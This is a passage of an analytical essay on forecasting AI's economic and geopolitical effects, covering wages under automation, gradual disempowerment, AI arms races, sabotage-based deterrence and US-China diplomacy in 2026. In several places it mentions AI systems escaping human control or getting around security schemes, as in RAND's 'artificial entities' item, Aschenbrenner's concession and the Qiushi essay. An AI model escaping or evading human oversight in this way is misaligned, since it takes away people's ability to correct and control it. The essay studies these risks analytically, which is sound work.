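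People may keep much of the supplementary work, but their wages stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of income approaches zero. By the higher estimates Restrepo cites, eight billion human brains perform about 10^28 operations a second, while computers might one day perform 10^54. If workers earned only the value of the computing they replaced, they would get less than one part in 10^26 of all income.

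Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, even if their wages became a tiny share of total income. Suppose a typical group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they had before. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so this gain is impossible, and workers in the AI economy must earn at least their old wages. The argument is about workers' combined earnings, so some workers could still lose a great deal. It fails if the AI economy would outbid the zone for land or energy that the zone needs.

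In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell shows how much depends on this last condition. Let Y be output, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, while A and B measure how productive each machine and worker is. If machines can fully replace people and nothing else is scarce, then

Y = AK + BL,

and one more worker always adds B, however many machines there are. Now suppose that machines and people crowd each other because they share scarce resources, so that

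Y = √(AK + BL).

One more worker then adds B/(2√(AK + BL)) to output. If machines increase the total under the root sign a hundredfold, wages fall to a tenth of their old level. Trammell thinks crowding is weak at present, since only a small share of output goes to natural resources. But wages could also fall without crowding if investors moved from tools that make workers more productive to machines that don't need workers.

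Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that faster invention could raise wages for many years, but expects crowding to lower them eventually. He argues that invention can't raise wages forever, since productivity growth of even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, more and more machines will share the same land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down in the same way, but never below subsistence for long, because people starved and labor became scarce again. Machines don't need food, so wages could fall to the cost of the energy the machines use.

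Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people might still live well on dividends, government payments or charity. In the comments on Trammell's essay, he told another reader that the two posts differed in emphasis but were consistent "in a minimal sense". Both posts give much the same conditions for falling wages. Barnett finds those conditions fairly plausible, and he supposed that Trammell either thought them less likely or had chosen not to judge.

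Korinek and Suh's model shows why the timing would be hard to foresee. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Workers are scarcer than machines, and earn more, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, this holds until machines can do 10/11, or about 91 percent, of tasks. In one of their examples, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do 83 percent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 percent, back to their starting level, before machines can do 91 percent. Someone who extrapolated from wages over the first 80 percent of tasks would forecast a further rise just before wages collapsed.

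That example keeps the amount of capital fixed. If people save and invest, capital accumulates and wages can hold up longer, or even recover. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, and wages fall and later rise again. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" might keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. The model is less informative about how far wages would fall. Trammell found that the answer depends on an arbitrary choice in the calculation, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice he and Suh made.

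### Programmers and American jobs in 2026

Programmers are a good test because AI has changed their work more than almost anyone's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that colleagues later undid did not rise. The doubling may overstate the real gain, because developers who must produce twice as many changes can split their work into smaller ones.

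Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on finished software as well as on coding. According to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The two increases in their study are consistent if coding had been about 36 percent of the work. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, would then raise releases by 30 percent. The rest of the work might include deciding what to build, checking it and getting approval. People who do this work become more valuable for a time because everyone else has to wait for them. As Genewein and colleagues point out, this also gives companies a stronger reason to automate their work.

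AI's effect on employment is still hard to see. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend, though it thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

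The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. A company that uses AI instead of hiring a graduate lays nobody off, so its decision doesn't appear in the count. The stalled hiring might partly reflect such decisions, or it might have nothing to do with AI.

Vinge's symptom has not clearly appeared. Unemployment of 4.0 percent is low, although the figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The low rate is good evidence that AI has not already made most people unemployable, but only weak evidence about the next decade, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages look strongest shortly before they fall.

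### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control over events without anyone taking it from them. Joy found an early version of this argument in a passage in a book by Kurzweil. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the decisions are too complicated for people to make and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned only after turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage.

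In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. Each time an institution replaces people with AI, it has less reason to consider people's wishes. People could lose influence this way without any AI system rebelling, and each replacement may seem sensible to whoever makes it.

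The process could also reinforce itself. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need to please citizens, and might let the companies write the rules. The companies could use their profits to influence what people read and believe, which might make people object less to the next step. An organization that refused to take part would fall behind its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people might eventually lose so much influence that they couldn't recover it, and that this could end in human extinction.

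Critics reply that the argument underestimates what AI could do for the people it replaces. If AI systems really served their users, citizens could ask them to read every proposed law, warn of threats to their interests and suggest how to respond. Shareholders could instruct managers without being able to do the managers' jobs. Retired people already have a lot of political influence in rich democracies, although few of them work. That example is only partly reassuring, because the people who pay for pensions expect to need them later, and machines would not.

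Trammell thinks full automation might make incomes more equal. Governments now hesitate to tax productive people heavily in case they work less, but taxing a robot's owner would not make the robot produce less. One of his readers worried that owners would use their growing share of income to gain political power and block such taxes. Each could be right about some countries, depending on how strong a country's institutions were when the shift to full automation began.

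Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will give up control. They expect companies and governments to keep people in charge of important decisions, and a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it. The diagnosis and chess results are a problem for this view, because someone who is much worse than a machine at a task will often be a poor judge of its work. People can still choose the machine's goals, as a patient can choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one without knowing any medicine. But they would need reliable evidence about the effects of each choice, and most of that evidence might come from the machines.

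Kaczynski thought that if machines made all their own decisions, nobody could make any conjectures about the results. This is the strong unpredictability claim again, and it leaves out what forecasters might learn about competing machines from economics and natural selection. If a small group of people kept control instead, forecasters would need to know what that group wanted. Forecasters now use opinion polls, election results and wage statistics to learn what millions of people want and can do, but these would be of little help in either case.

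## How geopolitical accounts of technology competition differ

Scholars of international politics also forecast the effects of powerful technologies, usually without any theory of machine minds. They assume that states remain the main actors and use technology to gain power. They also assume that states' interests stay recognizable, so forecasters can expect governments to want security and wealth and to fear stronger rivals. Finally, they assume that change is slow enough for people to follow over years, as historians have followed the decline of Britain.

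If the strong unpredictability claim is true, nobody can rely on any of these four assumptions after superintelligence. States might still exist, for example, but nobody could know that in advance. In 1993, Vinge rejected one of the assumptions outright when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. That is a forecast about superintelligence, so making it is inconsistent with holding the strong claim.

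Someone who holds the weak claim can accept that all four assumptions hold for a time but expect them to fail at different dates. Geopolitical forecasts that stop when superintelligence arrives are compatible with either claim. Most of the disagreement is about forecasts of what happens afterwards, such as who will dominate the world.

### Power through adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that invents a technology often gains less from it than the country that adopts it most widely. His theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in most parts of an economy. Schools and professional bodies train large numbers of ordinary engineers, who adapt the technology to one industry after another. Productivity then rises across the economy, often decades after the invention,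 and national power rises with it.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's evidence. Britain did well in the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanical and civil engineers in close contact with scientists and entrepreneurs. Germany later had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through more of its industries. In the 1980s, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, yet computers spread further and faster through the American economy. Ding concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China to spread the skills that AI requires.

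Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in retrospect, because it gives no way to identify a general-purpose technology in advance. He also finds it "devoid of politics". If shifts in power begin decades before anyone notices them, few politicians have a reason to act in time. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that governments sometimes block a technology's spread, as the Trump administration and Congress have tried to do with renewable energy. David Kang thinks that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States but that China is. Population may matter as well as skills, since Japan had about half as many people as the United States in the 1980s, while China now has about four times as many.

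The long delay mostly helps forecasters, because it gives them decades of warning once the technology is known. But the delay exists largely because people have to learn new skills and reorganize their work. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers so fast that its own replication could drive its spread. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers who install them, a country's supply of engineers would be a much weaker predictor of its future power.

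People are still a large part of the process. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security for *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone who can't open their jaw.

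### Whether growth outruns diffusion

In the 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg considered whether one small group might eventually dominate everyone else. If technology accumulates faster than knowledge of it spreads, the differences between groups will grow, though trade, open publication and copying reduce them. Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field, because advanced projects need many kinds of specialists. That was a good reason in 1998, but it would be weaker if a company could fill the specialist jobs with copies of an AI system.

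Suppose that a leader's technology grows at a continuous rate g, and that a follower copies everything after a delay of d years. The leader's advantage is then

leader/follower = e^(gd).

With steady growth and a fixed delay, this ratio stays constant, although the absolute gap grows exponentially. If growth speeds up, the ratio rises unless the delay shrinks to match. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a follower six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If growth became ten times as fast and the delay stayed at six months, the follower would have one part in 100,000. If the delay also fell to a tenth, about 18 days, the follower would again have about a third.

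Some signs suggest that delays can shrink. In 1993, Vinge thought that radical ideas were entering the general culture in about eighteen months, when they had once taken decades, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination. More recently, freely available AI models have stayed closer to the best ones than Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted. But copying a model is easier than copying the factories and power stations needed to run it at scale.

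In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge expected geography to matter less. He imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps "city block by city block". If he was right, comparing national averages would miss many of the most important differences in power.

### The race to be first

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, expects a lead in AI to turn into military dominance before rivals can copy it. In his scenario, AI systems first automate AI research and produce superintelligence. Billions of automated scientists and engineers then make decades of military progress in a few years, and robot factories mass-produce the weapons they design. He thinks the advantage could be great enough for the leading country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, by finding its submarines and building thousands of interceptors for each of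 its missiles.

His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 people, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion "mere months" might be enough.

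Aschenbrenner did not think the United States could take such a lead for granted. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as American ones for the same performance, which China could afford. China had also added about as much electrical capacity in ten years as the United States had in total, and he thought it could easily steal the important algorithms. He wanted a large American lead partly for safety, because a country only just ahead of its rival would be afraid to stop and check its systems.

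The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it appears from the casualty figures. Coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the technology was so effective partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Victory also didn't give the coalition control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Forecasting that one state will dominate the world is a much broader claim than forecasting the outcome of a battle.

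Sandberg set out what dominance would require. No other technology could be able to stop the dominant one, and simple methods such as hiding could not work against it. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and be willing to act even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not meet these conditions, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would be much better than 1940s spies at finding a hidden project.

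The argument also holds only if the winner can control what it has built. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about this, but he conceded that a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security scheme. If it did, the state that built it first would lose along with everyone else.

Other critics question Aschenbrenner's political forecasts. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on what political coalitions will do. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security measures Aschenbrenner expected. A Lawfare article pointed out in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it is not itself an error in the argument.

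### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that the trailing state would stand by while its rival built superintelligence. The rival might dominate the world if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it didn't. Either prospect gives the trailing state a reason to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert interference, then by open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centers. Because each side knows this, neither should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

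"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a crash program to win a monopoly on superintelligence. It argues that the data centers would be too large to hide and that the program would give China a reason to attack them. In its account, the most dangerous moment would come when a state started an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for fully automated AI research.

The trailing state's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let q be the chance that the rival's project will lead to disaster for the trailing state, L the loss if it does, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

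s × q × L > C.

If L is 100, C is 20 and sabotage works half the time, the trailing state should attempt sabotage when q is above 40 percent. An adviser who put q at 50 percent would therefore recommend it, while one who put q at 30 percent would recommend waiting. Forecasters whose dates for advanced AI differ by twenty years could easily disagree about q by 20 percentage points.

Pruet and colleagues explain how the pattern of AI progress affects whether a trailing state attacks its rival. If AI improves gradually as a state adds resources, the trailing state loses little by waiting and has no strong reason to attack. If AI abilities jump suddenly, the trailing state may expect to suffer more from its rival's success than from a war. A state that believes it will have time to respond later is less likely to strike now, even if that belief is mistaken.

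Preventive war based on a forecast is an old idea. John von Neumann reportedly favored attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces, because he thought war was coming anyway. If the American government had followed his advice, nobody could have shown his forecast was wrong.

*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that mutual sabotage doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that strikes first still expects retaliation from the other side's surviving missiles, so it does better not to strike. With sabotage, the leading state may gain by hiding its project, and the trailing state by attacking a little earlier. The paper concludes that the policy would make miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best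 Option*, reply that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even without such a policy, and that the right precautions could make the temptation less dangerous.

Their reply is reasonable about motives, but deterrence also depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. Satellites can photograph missile silos and large data centers but not a better algorithm, and Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data center may be essentially impossible to see from outside. A state might then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

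### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, gave a Senate subcommittee a list that draws on all three kinds of account. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could match a million of the best programmers at the touch of a button. His five problems are:

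1. **Wonder weapons.** AI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its target unable to retaliate in kind.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AI might change what makes a military strong, for example by making forces easier to find than to hide.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AI might act as a "malicious mentor" for people who want to make dangerous weapons but don't know how.
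4. **Artificial entities.** An AI system might escape human control and become an independent actor in world affairs.
5. **Instability.** States might start a war because of what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

Aschenbrenner expects wonder weapons, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope to manage instability. Mitre agrees with Ding about systemic shifts, telling the senators that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. Empowered nonexperts and artificial entities are harder to fit into any theory in which states are the main actors and technology is their instrument. Strategists have some experience with small groups that want terrible weapons, but none with a machine that has its own aims.

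The assumption that change can be followed over years might fail even without such a machine. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030, so that by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The US Navy is planning twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines, which are useful because they are so hard to find. Before the last one's first patrol, sensor science would be fifty years ahead of where the Navy would otherwise have expected it to be at the end of the submarine's life. None of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident predicting how AI would affect international security.

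### What a six-month lead would mean

Suppose the United States has an AI system that can do all AI research, and China will have an equally good one in six months. Ding's theory implies that the lead itself matters little. If 2.5 percent of American firms adopt the technology each year, starting at once, a quarter will be using it after ten years. If Chinese firms start six months later but 4 percent adopt it each year, China will catch up 16 months after the American start and reach 38 percent by the end of the ten years. A forecaster should therefore study training, regulation and business investment more closely than who came first.

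For Aschenbrenner, how much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving during those six months. In the smooth version of Li and colleagues' explosive model, a country that started six months before its rival would have software about three times as good as its rival's when the rival started. Ten months later, shortly before the model's blow-up date, its software would be nearly 400 times as good, although the lead would still be six months. Whether that would win a war depends on how useful the software was and whether the country could build weapons with it in time. A fixed delay in deploying better systems would also make the gap smaller than the model implies.

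Hendrycks and colleagues would expect China to act before the six-month lead ended. If Chinese intelligence took two months to understand what had happened and the government took another month to prepare a response, three months would remain for sabotage or negotiation. The American government might foresee this and slow the project or allow inspections. On this view, the lead is mainly a period of danger, and the most useful forecast is how each government will behave during it.

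Someone who held the strong unpredictability claim could say which country would probably build superintelligence first, but nothing useful about what would follow. A country with a six-month lead might dominate the world, share the technology, or disappear along with its rival, and knowing about the lead would not help predict which. Someone who held only the weak claim could add that the first system's goals would probably matter a great deal, and that investigators should try to identify them. They would still be much less confident about the outcome than a historian is about the effects of a six-month lead in building railways.

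These answers partly concern different periods. Ding's evidence covers decades, while an intelligence explosion might be over before most firms changed how they worked. If progress took many years, adoption might decide the outcome even if the first few months looked like a race.

### An arms race in its final hours

Vinge's case that the singularity could not be stopped relies on geopolitical assumptions. He argued in 1993 that governments would continue toward it even if they all understood the threat and were terrified of it. In his view, the "economic, military, even artistic" advantage of each step in automation was so great that a law against it would only ensure that someone else took the step first. He also thought competition would defeat safety rules, because any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the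 more dangerous versions.

Vinge had to predict how states and companies with familiar motives would behave before he could conclude that a future he considered unpredictable was coming.

The record of banned weapons partly supports Vinge's argument. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly violated it with an enormous weapons program. But the United States, which had given up such weapons in 1969, did not lose the Cold War as a result. A ban can therefore survive some cheating if the cheater gains little. Vinge's argument is strongest if a small lead in AI is decisive, and much weaker if Ding is right that the first to invent something often gains less than those who use it well. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed limits on the pace of AI, which a purely competitive theory would not have predicted, but they have not yet shown that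 rivals will comply.

In 1998, Vinge described what competition might look like just before the singularity. Two states have military programs to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever succeeds first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the arms race ends up "telescoping down to final hours where very big chances are taken". He thought this might cause human extinction, whereas even a nuclear war would probably have little effect on technical progress. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) lists the "chaotic climax of a military arms race" as one way a sudden takeoff could happen.

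In this account, two states compete to build the first superintelligence, and each fears the other for reasons a diplomat from 1914 would recognize. A strategist could understand events until nearly the end. Lack of time is the first difficulty, because a government that needs a week to check an intelligence report must act on what it already believes when its rival may finish tomorrow. This pressure exists as long as both states believe the first superintelligence will bring final victory, even if they are wrong.

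A strategist could therefore predict that the two governments would take terrible risks, and could recommend ways to avoid this years ahead. Vinge's limit on prediction would apply to what happened after one of these gambles succeeded. The scenario also gives governments a reason to agree on inspections and emergency contacts early, while they still have weeks to decide whether to believe each other.

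### What the United States and China did in 2026

The two governments took some steps of this kind in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel could help if one side mistook an accident for an attack, but it would help less if one side was trying to hide a project.

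Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Without an agreed text, neither government could easily show that the other had broken the agreement.

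On October 16, between the two meetings, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) explains that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

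Someone who believes in the race could see the controls as an attempt to protect a national advantage. The exemptions fit Ding's theory better, because they let Chinese AI keep spreading and winning users abroad. The commerce ministry also cited preventing misuse, which is close to Mitre's worry about empowered nonexperts. A government can have all these aims at once, so the draft is poor evidence for choosing between the theories. The final list may be more informative, especially if it restricts the open models that foreign developers already rely on.

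In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

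Aschenbrenner had expected the Party to make an all-out effort to compete once it understood what advanced AI could do. The essay suggests that some people close to the leadership now take that possibility seriously and worry about losing control as well as losing the race. But the essay does not establish government policy, and a government that feared falling behind would also have a reason to publish warnings that might slow its rival. American officials could learn more from whether China lets outsiders inspect its largest data centers.
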